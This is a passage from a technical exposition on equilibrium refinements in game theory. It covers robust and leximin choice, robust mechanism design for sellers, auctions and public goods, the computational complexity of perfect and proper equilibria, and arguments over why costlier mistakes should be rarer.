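- *properly robust* if it is optimal under some full-support LPS that makes states where the option pays less infinitely more likely than states where it pays more.

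In the modified table, the levels L, R, C give D the payoff list (1, 5, 2) and U the list (1, 4, 3), so D is perfectly robust. But D yields less in C than in R, so properness requires C to come before R. The lists then become (1, 2, 5) for D and (1, 3, 4) for U, which makes U better, and only U is properly robust.

With finitely many states, the robust options are exactly the maxmin options. A robust option's expected payoff at the first level equals its worst payoff. No other option has a higher expected payoff at that level, and an option's guarantee can't exceed its expected payoff, so no other option has a higher guarantee. Conversely, the minimax theorem provides a distribution over states under which no option's expected payoff exceeds the best guarantee. A maxmin option's expected payoff equals that guarantee, so the distribution puts positive probability only on that option's worst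 states and can serve as a one-level LPS.

Every perfectly robust option is maxmin, and it is also admissible because full support rules out weakly dominated options. Kambhampati proves that every admissible maxmin option is perfectly robust when the choice set consists of a finite set of options and all lotteries over them. As with perfect equilibrium, adding a second level of beliefs is enough if that level gives every state positive probability and makes the option optimal.

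Similarly, every properly robust option is optimal under leximin, and the converse holds for a finite set of options with lotteries. To build the LPS for a leximin-optimal option, we let level $k$ cover the states that give its $k$ lowest payoff values. If no belief covering exactly those states made the option optimal, some lottery would weakly dominate it there. Mixing a little of that lottery into the option would then raise its sorted list of payoffs, which contradicts its optimality under leximin.

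The proofs of both converses need a finite set of options because, in an infinite set, an admissible option may not be a best reply to any belief that gives every state positive probability. Suppose there are two states and the options' payoffs $(x,y)$ fill the disc $x^2+y^2\le 1$. The option (1, 0) is admissible, since no other option gives 1 in the first state. But if the second state has positive probability, a nearby point on the circle with $y>0$ has a higher expected payoff. The applications below all have infinitely many options, so Kambhampati constructs the supporting beliefs for them directly.

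Lotteries matter too, as another of Kambhampati's tables shows:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **D** | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **M** | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Without lotteries, leximin selects D, whose sorted payoffs are (3, 4, 4), over U and M, which both have (3, 3, 6). But D is not optimal under any full-support LPS, because U or M does better at the first level that includes L or R. With lotteries, the even mixture of U and M has payoffs (4.5, 3, 4.5) and is both the only leximin optimal choice and the only properly robust one.

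These definitions restrict only the person's beliefs. In a proper equilibrium, Nature's strategy would also have to be optimal under beliefs of the same kind. Suppose there are two states, and option T gives a payoff of 0 in both, while option M gives −1 in the first and 0 in the second. T is properly robust under a belief with the second state at level 1 and the first at level 2. But if Nature is an adversary who wants low payoffs, the first state weakly dominates the second, so T and the second state do not even form a perfect equilibrium.

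In a finite game, we can solve this by pairing T with the first state. More generally, a leximin choice survives Dresher's procedure, so it forms a proper equilibrium with any proper strategy of Nature. That theorem doesn't cover games with infinitely many options, so Kambhampati could only conjecture that the properly robust choice in the next example belongs to a proper equilibrium.

### A seller's menu

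A seller offers a menu of versions of a product, each with a quality and a price. A buyer of type $\theta$ values quality $q$ at $\theta q$, and producing it costs $q^2/2$. The seller cannot observe the buyer's type. The efficient quality, which maximises value minus cost, is $q=\theta$.

Suppose first that the possible types are 1 and 2. The seller can earn at most 0.5 from type 1, by offering quality 1 at a price of 1. Offering only that version guarantees 0.5, since both types would buy it. Every maxmin menu therefore includes this offer for type 1 and earns at least 0.5 from type 2.

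Type 2 would gain $2-1=1$ from buying the version meant for type 1. A better version of quality $q$ must leave type 2 at least as well off, so its price can be at most $2q-1$. The seller's profit from type 2 is then at most

$$2q-1-\frac{q^2}{2},$$

which is at least 0.5 for every $q$ from 1 to 3. All of these qualities are worst-case optimal at suitable prices. But the profit is highest at $q=2$, where the price is 3 and the profit is 1. This menu weakly dominates all the other maxmin menus, so it is the only perfectly robust one.

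A seller who maximises ordinary expected profit would usually choose differently. If type 2 had probability 1/4, this seller would reduce the cheaper version's quality to 2/3. Type 2 would then find that version less attractive, so the seller could raise the price of the better one from 3 to about 3.33.

Now add a third type, who values quality at $3q$. If the version for type 2 has quality $q$ and costs $2q-1$, type 3 could gain $q+1$ by buying it, and the seller must leave type 3 at least that much. With the efficient quality of 3 for type 3, the profits from types 2 and 3 are

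$$2q-1-\frac{q^2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac72-q.$$

Raising the middle quality from 1 to 2 therefore increases the profit from type 2 but reduces the profit from type 3:

| Quality for type 2 | Profit from type 1 | Profit from type 2 | Profit from type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (efficient)** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **1.5** | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 |
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

All three menus are perfectly robust. The last is optimal if the first level of the seller's belief is type 1, the second is type 3 and the third is type 2. The seller then maximises profit from type 1 first, then from type 3, and considers type 2 last. The menu with quality 1.5 is optimal if the second level gives type 2 probability 2/3 and type 3 probability 1/3.

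Properness eliminates both distorted menus. The menu with quality 1 earns less from type 2 than from type 3, so the seller must consider type 2 infinitely more likely than type 3. At the first level where type 2 appears, type 3 still has probability zero, so the efficient menu does better because it earns 1 from type 2 instead of 0.5 and the same from type 1. The same argument eliminates every middle quality other than 2. Leximin also selects the efficient menu, since (0.5, 1, 1.5) has a larger second entry than (0.5, 0.5, 2.5).

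Kambhampati proves that for any finite number of types, the only properly robust menu gives every type the efficient quality at the highest prices compatible with the buyers' choices. In the usual analysis, where the seller has a single probability distribution over types, the seller gives the highest type the efficient quality and lowers the quality for the other types in order to charge the types above them more. A seller with strictly ranked beliefs never does this, because the gain would come from a type the seller considers infinitely less likely than the one whose quality is lowered.

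### Auctions and public goods

The result for auctions is similar. Several bidders compete for one item, and each values it at an amount from a finite list. Kambhampati considers rules under which truthful bidding is always optimal and never leaves a bidder worse off. A perfectly robust auction can still be wasteful. With two bidders and possible values of 1, 2 and 3, one such auction leaves the item unsold half the time when both value it at 2, which lets the seller charge more when one of them values it at 3.

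A properly robust auction always gives the item to a bidder with the highest value and charges as much as truthful bidding allows. Properness also determines how to break ties, except at the highest possible value. If the bids are 1 and 2 and the winner would have won a tie at 1 with probability $t$, the seller can charge $t+2(1-t)$. An even tie-break gives revenue of 1.5 whichever bidder has the higher value. A tie-break of 0.8 to 0.2 gives 1.2 in one case and 1.8 in the other, which is worse under leximin. As the gaps between possible values shrink, the rule approaches the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

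With a public good, properness leads to inefficiency. Suppose a profit-maximising firm can build a project that every resident will use. Each resident values it at 1 or 0, and it costs one half per resident, so building is efficient if more than half value it. If the firm followed this rule and all five residents of a village valued the project, any one of them could deny it and the firm would still build. The firm therefore could not charge anyone and would lose 2.5. Never building guarantees a profit of 0, so the efficient rule is not even a maxmin choice.

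Under the only properly robust rule, the firm builds the project with probability 0.16 if three of the five residents value it, 0.48 if four do and 1 if all five do. Because the firm builds less often when only four residents value the project, a resident who denies valuing it when all five do makes it less likely to be built. The firm can therefore charge for the project. With these probabilities, the firm earns the same profit, about 0.08, whenever building is worthwhile.

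In larger groups, the firm rarely builds unless almost everyone values the project. The following probabilities apply when 80% of residents do:

| Residents | Number who value the project | Probability of building |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.098 |
| 55 | 44 | 0.00014 |

With these values and costs, Kambhampati's general bound implies that the probability of building is at most $2^{-m}$ when $m$ residents do not value the project. The result differs from the seller's menu because different states are worst for the designer. Under the efficient menu, profit rises with the buyer's type, so the seller worries first about low types and has no reason to distort what they get. Under the efficient building rule, the firm does worst when many residents value the project, because it then cannot make them pay. To protect its profit in those cases, it has to build less often when fewer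 residents value the project.

### Is the pessimistic ordering reasonable?

Kambhampati defends the strict ordering as consistent. A seller who worries most about the least profitable buyer should worry next about the second least profitable one, and the order "type 1, type 3, type 2" violates this. But this consistency can lower expected profit. Compared with the menu that gives type 2 quality 1, the efficient menu earns 0.5 more from type 2 and 1 less from type 3, so a seller who maximizes expected profit would prefer it only if type 2 were more than twice as likely as type 3. Properness requires the seller to choose the efficient menu even with good evidence that the two types are equally common.

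The village firm gives up more by using the properly robust rule. A simpler rule, building only when all five residents value the project, is also perfectly robust and earns 2.5 in that case and 0 otherwise. The properly robust rule gives up almost all of that 2.5 to earn 0.08 in the other cases where building is worthwhile. If each resident independently had an even chance of valuing the project, the simpler rule would earn about 0.078 on average and the properly robust rule about 0.040.

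In a game, respect for preferences is justified because opponents have reasons to avoid mistakes that would hurt them. That justification is missing here, since buyers do not become more common because a seller earns less from them. The required ranking of states also depends on the option, so the same person may have to use different rankings to justify different options. This makes the ranking look more like an attitude to risk than a belief about the world. Kambhampati notes that Andrew Mackenzie derived leximin in 2024 from an axiom of maximal risk aversion, using a single probability distribution and lexicographic utilities.

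Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defend worst-case analysis by arguing that the environments hardest for a designer tend to be simple, and that rules with a high guarantee will keep working when circumstances change. They recall that when Myerson was developing his auction theory in the late 1970s, he tried three examples on a university computer. Only the one with independent values made private information costly to the seller, and that case became the standard model. This argument supports maximising the guarantee but gives no reason to rank the remaining states by how bad they are.

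A less demanding alternative is to be pessimistic only at the first level. In 2022, Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan proposed that a designer first find the worst-case optimal choices and then pick the one that does best under a plausible conjecture. A seller who conjectures that type 2 is three times as likely as type 3 would give type 2 a quality of 5/3. The seller can therefore use evidence about buyers without reducing the guarantee.

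However, *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) shows that the guarantee of a design tailored to a finite list of types can fail when the list is slightly wrong. In the seller's example, a buyer who values quality at $0.99q$ would refuse even the cheapest version, and profit would fall from 0.5 to 0. Every maxmin menu has the same offer for type 1, so none of the refinements helps. Adding 0.99 to the list would only move the problem to buyers just below it. Ball and Kattwinkel instead have the designer guard against every probability distribution within a fixed distance of the original ones, so that a small error in the list can reduce the guarantee only slightly.

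## How hard is it to compute perfect and proper equilibria?

The games so far have been small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, the difficulty depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the game. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, and computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable if such an algorithm can solve it.

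### Problems that always have a solution

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the computational problem is to find one. Researchers classify the difficulty of such problems using complexity classes based on fixed points. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a continuous, piecewise linear function. FIXP also allows functions that multiply and divide variables. Their fixed points can be irrational, so a variant called FIXP$_a$ requires only a point within a chosen distance of an exact fixed point.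 A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXP-complete with three or more. The number of players matters because a player's expected payoff is linear in a single opponent's probabilities but contains products of the opponents' probabilities when there are several.

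Finding a proper equilibrium is no easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, because every proper equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and it is also no harder. Troels Bjerre Sørensen showed in 2012 that the two-player problem is in PPAD. Hansen and Lund, in *Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium*, proved that approximating a proper equilibrium is FIXP$_a$-complete for three or more players. They also extended the PPAD result to games with many players in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games.

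To approximate a proper equilibrium, an algorithm must return a profile close to an exact one. For Nash equilibrium, one might instead accept a profile from which nobody can gain much by deviating, but that test is too weak for proper equilibrium. In the original entry game, nobody gains by deviating from (Out, Fight), yet the game has only one proper equilibrium and (Out, Fight) is not close to it.

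### Checking a proper equilibrium

To check a Nash equilibrium, we only have to compare the payoffs of each player's pure strategies. In a two-player game, we can check perfection in polynomial time by using linear programming to test whether both strategies are admissible. Hansen and Lund proved that checking properness is NP-complete, even for a pure equilibrium of a two-player game.

Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle has $n$ statements, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three *literals* (statements or their negations), at least one of which must be true. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard NP-complete problem. In the game, each player can name a literal, a statement or a clause, or choose one of two other strategies, $f$ and $g$. If either player chooses $g$, both get 1. All strategies therefore do equally well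 against $g$, so whether $(g,g)$ is proper depends entirely on the players' mistakes.

We can use lexicographic beliefs to work out what these mistakes must look like. At the first level where each player's belief includes a strategy other than $g$, the strategies that appear must be the opponent's best alternatives to $g$, because the beliefs respect preferences. These alternatives are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium of the game without $g$. One such equilibrium is $(f,f)$, which gives each player a payoff of 2, but then $f$ would be better than $g$, so these beliefs could not support $(g,g)$.

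Hansen and Lund chose the payoffs so that every other equilibrium of the smaller game gives a solution to the puzzle. Suppose both players name each of the $n$ true literals with equal probability, which earns each player 1. A player who instead names a clause earns 2 minus the number of true literals in it. If some clause has no true literals, naming it earns 2, so the players are not in equilibrium. So $(g,g)$ is proper exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

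The trembles are hard to find but quick to check, so an algorithm can return a *symbolic* proper equilibrium. This gives each strategy's relative probability as a polynomial in $\varepsilon$, and the resulting profile must be ε-proper for every small enough $\varepsilon$. For example, one symbolic proper equilibrium of the entry game with Blunder has ratios $1:\varepsilon:\varepsilon^2$ for the entrant and $1:\varepsilon$ for the incumbent. To check them, we write each strategy's payoff in terms of $\varepsilon$ and compare the payoffs for small $\varepsilon$. Without the trembles, even checking whether a profile is perfect is NP-hard with three or more players.

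### Linear programs for zero-sum games

Zero-sum games are much easier, because a linear program finds a maximin strategy and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. To avoid listing corners as Dresher's procedure does, Miltersen and Sørensen describe the set of surviving strategies by its inequalities. For every column already set aside, they require the strategy to keep earning at least the value from the round in which that column dropped out. Each round then needs two linear programs:

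- One finds the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee against the remaining columns, subject to these inequalities.
- The other finds the remaining columns against which some surviving strategy earns more than this guarantee.

The second program adds up player 1's surplus over the guarantee against each column, but counts at most 1 per column. It also lets the weights on player 1's strategies sum to more than 1. Large enough weights can then raise any positive surplus to 1, so the total equals the number of columns that player 1 can exploit.

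In the penny game with teasing, Alice can guarantee 0. A weight of 1 on each guess gives her a surplus of 1 against a penny hidden either heads up or tails up, and 0 against teasing, so the program identifies both ways of hiding a penny as mistakes. In the next round, the coin toss leaves no surplus, and the procedure stops.

Every round sets aside at least one column, so the number of linear programs grows only in proportion to the number of pure strategies. Each program is about as large as the one for an ordinary maximin strategy.

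In a game tree, a player with 30 yes-or-no decisions can have more than a billion plans, so writing out the table first would make even this method too slow. The *sequence form*, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel used to solve zero-sum trees in the 1990s, avoids the table. It describes a strategy by assigning a probability to each sequence of the player's own moves. There are no more sequences than points in the tree, and linear equations keep the probabilities consistent. For example, the probabilities of "In, then Enter" and "In, then Blunder" must add up to that of "In".

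Miltersen and Sørensen adapted Dresher's procedure to this form in 2007. Each round now identifies mistaken moves rather than mistaken plans, and there are at most as many rounds as the opponent has moves. In some games, this takes exponentially fewer rounds than applying Dresher's original procedure to the table.

If the players always know all previous moves, backward induction is enough. For each position, we calculate player 1's payoff under correct play and an optimistic payoff that allows for the opponent's mistakes. Among correct moves that give the opponent a chance to make such mistakes, player 1 plays each with probability inversely proportional to the difference between the two payoffs. In the game with Up and Down, the differences are 1 and 2, so player 1 chooses Up twice as often.

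*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) lists polynomial-time results for eight refinements in zero-sum game trees, including quasi-perfect and extensive-form perfect equilibrium. It adds a result for *extensive-form proper equilibrium*, which ranks mistakes separately at each information set and accounts for the player's own later mistakes. ChatGPT contributed substantially to developing the theorem and its proof.

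One difficulty is finding what players would do at points that equilibrium play never reaches. In Blume and Meier's example, where a player can take 1 at once or wait and choose between 1 and 0 later, waiting counts as a mistake here. If each mistake has probability $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the sequences "wait" and "wait, then take 1" have probabilities

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\varepsilon}{(1+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

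Both probabilities go to zero, so we can't work out from their limits what the player would do after waiting. But their ratio is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which goes to 1, so the player would take the 1. Ganzfried's algorithm therefore keeps the probabilities as functions of $\varepsilon$ and divides them before taking the limit.

### Sorting decisions instead of plans

The complexity of proper equilibrium in game trees that are not zero-sum was open until February 2026. The usual approach, Kohlberg and Mertens's orderings, requires sorting all of a player's plans by payoff. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is intractable even in a very simple setting.

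Suppose a player makes $d$ yes-or-no decisions, and each "yes" lowers their payoff by a fixed amount. A plan is one combination of answers, and its total loss is the sum of the losses from each "yes". If the plans have probabilities proportional to $1,\varepsilon,\varepsilon^2,\dots$ in order of increasing total loss, the chance of saying yes to a particular decision is roughly $\varepsilon^k$, where $k$ is the number of plans with a smaller total loss than that "yes" alone. Finding $k$ requires counting the combinations of losses that add up to less than a given amount. This is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

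Zhang and colleagues found other trembles that work. They sort the decisions by how much payoff the player loses by saying yes, from least to most, and let the player say yes to the $i$-th with probability $\varepsilon^i$. This requires sorting only $d$ decisions instead of $2^d$ plans. The trembles are valid only if they come from some distribution over all the plans in which plans that lose more payoff are much rarer.

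Take three decisions with costs 1, 2 and 4. We first give probabilities $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon^3$ to the three plans with a single "yes", and the remaining probability to the plan with none, so plans with several yeses have probability zero. To give the plan "yes to 1 and 2" a probability of $\delta$, we take $\delta$ from each of "yes to 1 only" and "yes to 2 only", and add $\delta$ to "no to everything". The chance of a "yes" to each decision stays the same.

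This plan loses 3, so it should be rarer than "yes to 2 only", which loses 2, but more common than "yes to 3 only", which loses 4. Setting $\delta=\varepsilon^{2.5}$ achieves this. If a "yes" to the third decision lost 2.5 instead, we could set $\delta=\varepsilon^{3.5}$, and the chance of each "yes" would again be the same. In general, a plan loses at least as much as any single "yes" in it, so we can always make it rare enough to fit in this way. The algorithm never has to make these adjustments, because it is enough to prove that they are possible.

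The ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring plans in this example is $\sqrt\varepsilon$, not $\varepsilon$, but it still goes to zero. A fixed ratio would be a problem because the probabilities soon become too long to write down as decisions are added. With ten decisions in which saying yes lowers the payoff by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, an ε-proper strategy with $\varepsilon=1/2$ must give saying yes to the last decision a probability below $10^{-151}$. The algorithm avoids such numbers because it has to compute only the limit.

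In a game tree, sequences of moves replace the separate decisions. For each sequence, we find the best payoff of any plan that includes it. We then require a sequence with a lower best payoff to have at most $\varepsilon$ times the probability of one with a higher best payoff. When the entrant expects the incumbent to yield, the best payoff is 2 for both "In" and "In, then Enter", 1 for "Out" and −4 for "In, then Blunder". Blundering must therefore be much rarer than staying out, and staying out much rarer than going in.

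Zhang and colleagues prove that the equilibria satisfying these conditions converge to exactly the proper equilibria. The problem is therefore in PPAD for two players and in FIXP$_a$ for more, so finding a proper equilibrium of a game tree has the same complexity as finding a Nash equilibrium. In *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Hou, Cao and Dang (2026) independently found a closely related characterisation, which they use to compute proper equilibria by following a smooth path of equilibria through a series of modified games.

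The result does not extend to all games with compact descriptions. In a *polytope game*, each player's pure strategies are the corners of a shape defined by linear inequalities. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium of such a game is NP-hard, even with two players who always receive the same payoff.

Their proof uses the problem of giving each number in a list a plus or minus sign so that the total is zero. Player 1 can choose signs or pass, and earns more from a higher total, up to 1. (Some strategies assign fractions instead of signs, so a total of 1 is always possible.) Passing earns player 1 less than a total of 0 but more than a total of −1. Player 2 can accept a small bet that wins if the total is 0, loses the same amount if player 1 passes, and pays nothing if the total is 1.

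Player 1 aims for a total of 1, so player 2's choice depends on player 1's most likely mistake. If some choice of signs gives 0, that is a milder mistake than passing, and player 2 accepts the bet. Otherwise passing is the mildest mistake, and player 2 refuses. Anyone who could find a proper equilibrium could therefore tell whether the numbers balance. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first natural class of games in which finding a refined equilibrium is harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, under standard complexity assumptions.

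### Do refined strategies play better?

Miltersen and Sørensen wanted better strategies for game-playing software. Koller and Avi Pfeffer had noticed that strategies from the standard linear program could fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. These strategies still guarantee the value of the game, so the practical question is how much more a refined strategy would earn.

Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, tested this in several games with hidden information. They computed the best and worst results that any Nash equilibrium strategy could achieve against each opponent, then measured where the refined strategies fell in that range. Some opponents used strategies taken from two game-solving algorithms before they had converged. Others followed a model of human play in which worse mistakes are less likely.

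The equilibrium strategies varied widely in how well they did. The refined strategies beat the worst of them and usually came close to the best. The refined strategies differed very little from one another, and in these games admissibility, which only rules out weakly dominated strategies, did nearly as well as the most demanding refinements. The algorithm for proper equilibrium also suffered from rounding errors in larger games.

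Refinement can matter even against a perfect opponent if a program solves only part of a game at a time. Programs for poker and similar games often compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then improve it during play for the part they have reached. To keep the new strategy safe, they solve a modified game in which the opponent can either enter that part or take a fixed payoff. If the opponent takes the payoff, Nash equilibrium places few restrictions on play in the part not entered, just as it allows the incumbent to plan a price war when the entrant stays out. But in the real game, the opponent may well have entered that part already.

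Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a coin-guessing game in which player 1 can also forfeit and lose 1. Forfeiting is strictly dominated, yet a rough strategy that forfeits half the time is an equilibrium strategy in one common version of the modified game. They solve this by letting the opponent tremble only when choosing whether and where to enter. This is weaker than perfect or proper equilibrium, but it adds little computation and avoids the numerical problems caused by trembles at every move.

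They tested it on small versions of poker, liar's dice and the bidding game Goofspiel. For each game they used 45 rough strategies, 25 from different stages of an equilibrium-finding algorithm and 20 random. They measured *exploitability*, the amount a best-replying opponent could gain beyond the value of the game. Adding the trembles did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, in some cases by more than half. Exploitability fell most in the version where the opponent chooses between entering and a fixed payoff. With trembles based on the opponent's rough strategy, this version did about as well as assuming that the opponent had followed that strategy. That assumption is a popular shortcut, but it can leave a program more exploitable than before.

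## Why should costlier mistakes be less likely, and do people play this way?

Properness rules out the price war in the entry game with Blunder because it makes the probability of the entrant's worst mistake negligible compared with that of its milder one. Myerson's definition imposes this ranking without deriving it. The obvious defence is that people take more care when more is at stake, and several models test whether that is enough to justify the ranking.

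### Paying to avoid mistakes

Selten suggested studying games in which players can make their mistakes rarer, but only through effort that lowers their payoff. Van Damme developed the idea in *Control Costs* (1991), and van Damme and Weibull use a simple version of it in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (2000). In their version, each player chooses an intended strategy and a mistake probability $\varepsilon$. The player plays the intended strategy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks at random from all their strategies, with fixed odds.

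The player pays $\delta v(\varepsilon)$ for taking care, where $\delta$ is a small number. The cost rises as $\varepsilon$ falls, each further reduction costs more than the last, and eliminating mistakes completely would be infinitely costly. If a mistake lowers the player's expected payoff by $l$, the player does best to choose $\varepsilon$ so that

$$-v'(\varepsilon)=\frac{l}{\delta}.$$

With the cost function $v(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon-\ln\varepsilon$, this gives

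$$\varepsilon=\frac{\delta}{\delta+l}.$$

When $\delta=0.001$, a player makes a mistake that lowers their payoff by 1 about once in 1,000 times, and a mistake that lowers it by 10 about once in 10,000. Worse mistakes are rarer, as Myerson supposed. But as $\delta$ goes to zero, the smaller mistake stays about 10 times as likely as the larger one, whereas properness requires this ratio to grow without limit.

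Other cost functions of this kind have the same problem. If the costlier mistake became negligible compared with the cheaper one, mistake probabilities would have to fall very steeply as the stakes rose. The total cost of eliminating mistakes would then be finite, which contradicts the assumption that perfect control is infinitely costly. (Some contrived cost functions make the ratio fluctuate for ever, and van Damme and Weibull exclude them with a regularity condition.)

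A finite ratio between the probabilities of two mistakes matters when the rarer one has larger consequences for the opponent. Suppose the entrant controls each mistake separately and makes each with a probability inversely proportional to the payoff it loses by making it. If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant loses 1 by playing Enter instead of Out, and 5 by playing Blunder. Enter is then five times as likely as Blunder, and Yield is still the incumbent's better plan. But if fighting gained the incumbent 20 against Blunder instead of 1, Fight would be better. Under properness, the incumbent would have to ignore that gain, however large it was.

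Control costs do not even guarantee a perfect equilibrium. Van Damme and Weibull give this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

T weakly dominates B, so (T, L) is the only perfect equilibrium. Suppose that a player who makes a mistake tosses a coin between the two strategies, and that both players have the cost function above. A mistake costs player 2 an average of 1, so player 2's mistake probability is about $\delta$, and player 2 plays R with probability about $\delta/2$. This makes B worse than T by about $\delta$, and a coin toss worse by about $\delta/2$. Player 1's mistake probability is therefore about

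$$\frac{\delta}{\delta+\delta/2}=\frac23,$$

and player 1 plays B about a third of the time, even in the limit. (Van Damme and Weibull give a quarter, because they omit a factor of one half from player 1's loss.) The danger that player 1 faces shrinks as fast as the price of care, so full care is never worthwhile.

Giving perfect control a finite control cost does not solve this. With $v(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon-\varepsilon+1$, the mistake probability is $e^{-l/\delta}$, so in the limit the probability of a mistake that loses 10 is negligible relative to that of one that loses 1. But player 2's mistakes then become so rare that player 1 stops taking care and, in the limit, tosses the coin every time.

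In *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, Stahl (1990) lets players influence which mistakes they make, at a cost proportional to how much they reduce the randomness of those mistakes. The equilibria that survive are always perfect, but some are not proper, and some proper equilibria do not survive. Control costs can therefore explain why costlier mistakes are rarer, but not why a player should treat them as negligible.

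### Choosing a backup

In *A Strategic Foundation for Proper Equilibrium*, Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012) object that Myerson's players are passive, because their mistakes follow a ranking the players did not choose. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) repeats the objection and gives the players a more active role.

In this version, each of a player's strategies may turn out to be unavailable, with the same small probability $\varepsilon$ and independently of the others. The player therefore prepares a complete list, with a first choice, a backup, a second backup and so on. The player ends up using the strategy in position $k$ with probability

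$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^{k-1}.$$

If a player has no strategy available, nobody plays and everyone gets 0. This possibility doesn't affect anyone's choice, because it is equally likely for every list. A *fall back proper equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of these games as the players' values of $\varepsilon$, which may differ, go to zero.

The probabilities have the same ratios, $1:\varepsilon:\varepsilon^2$ and so on, as those in Kohlberg and Mertens's game of orderings, but for a new reason. Players list their strategies from best to worst because that is the best list to have if something goes wrong.

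Kleppe and colleagues prove that every finite game has a fall back proper equilibrium and that all such equilibria are proper. The two concepts coincide in two-player games, but with three players some proper equilibria may not be fall back proper. In their example, one proper equilibrium requires player 1's second-best strategy to be at least about twice as likely as player 2's, and player 2's third-best strategy to be at least about five times as likely as player 1's. Myerson's trembles can satisfy both conditions, but backup lists cannot, because a player who uses the second entry with probability close to $\varepsilon$ must use the third with probability close to $\varepsilon^2$.

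The story fits some mistakes better than others. A diner whose favourite dish has sold out will order the next best, but a typist who misses a key will hit a neighbouring one, whatever the consequences. The story also depends on strategies becoming unavailable independently. If whatever prevents the entrant from staying out usually prevents it from entering normally too, Blunder could be more likely than Enter, and the incumbent would be right to plan a price war.

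### Beliefs without mistakes

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's theorems do not require anyone to make mistakes. The ranking describes how players think about each other, so it does not depend on what causes errors or how hard they are to avoid.

Schuhmacher and Asheim's concept of proper rationalizability keeps this reasoning without assuming an equilibrium. Schulte (2003), in *Respect for Public Preferences and Iterated Backward Inference*, points out how Asheim weakened the condition. Blume and colleagues require a player to respect the opponent's actual preferences, while Asheim requires a player to respect only the preferences they believe the opponent has. As before, both players rule nothing out, and each is certain that the other reasons the same way.

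Schulte uses a short version of the Centipede game, in which players take turns to end the game or let it continue:

```
Player 1
├── Take ──── (1, 0)
└── Leave ─── Player 2
              ├── Take ──── (0, 2)
              └── Leave ─── Player 1
                            ├── Take ──── (3, 1)
                            └── Leave ─── (2, 4)
```

1. For player 1, the plan "Leave, then Take" weakly dominates "Leave, then Leave". A player 1 who rules nothing out therefore prefers it.
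2. Player 2 must consider "Leave, then Take" infinitely more likely than "Leave, then Leave". If player 1 has left and will take next time, player 2 gets 2 from taking and 1 from leaving. Player 2 therefore prefers to take.
3. Player 1 must consider it infinitely more likely that player 2 will take than leave. Player 1 then expects 0 from leaving and gets 1 from taking, so player 1 takes immediately.

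The players reach the backward induction solution without assuming that their beliefs about each other are correct. Schulte proves the same for every finite two-player tree in which the players know all previous moves and backward induction has a unique solution.

Step 2 keeps Selten's assumption that someone who makes an unexpected move will play sensibly afterwards. Another explanation for the move is that player 1's payoffs are not what player 2 thought.

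*Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information* (Liu, 2018) shows that proper rationalizability is compatible with this explanation too. Suppose player 2 gets 3 from C, 2 from D and 1 from E. D would become the best choice if it paid slightly over 1 more, and E if it paid slightly over 2 more. Player 1 can consider a small error about player 2's payoffs infinitely more likely than a larger one, instead of considering D a more likely mistake than E. Liu proves that in two-player games this reinterpretation supports exactly the same choices. Someone who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell whether the players doubt each other's rationality or are unsure of each other's payoffs.

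This gives properness another defence, but also makes it easier to challenge. Small errors about payoffs are not always more likely than large ones. The incumbent may know the entrant's profits almost exactly, but still suspect that someone who wants to wreck the market has bought the entrant.

### Doubts about payoffs

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine consider an analyst who is nearly certain of a game's payoffs in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (1987). They argue that the analyst should hesitate to reject an equilibrium if games arbitrarily close to this one have strict equilibria arbitrarily close to that equilibrium. Strict equilibria satisfy all the standard refinements, so the analyst could not reject them in those games.

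Whether (Out, Fight) can be justified depends on which games count as close to the original entry game. Tiny changes to the payoffs in its tree do not justify it, because the incumbent still gets about 2 from yielding and about 0 from fighting, but a tiny probability of very different payoffs does. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$, entering gives the entrant 2 even in a price war, and the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 0 from yielding. Only the entrant knows whether these payoffs apply.

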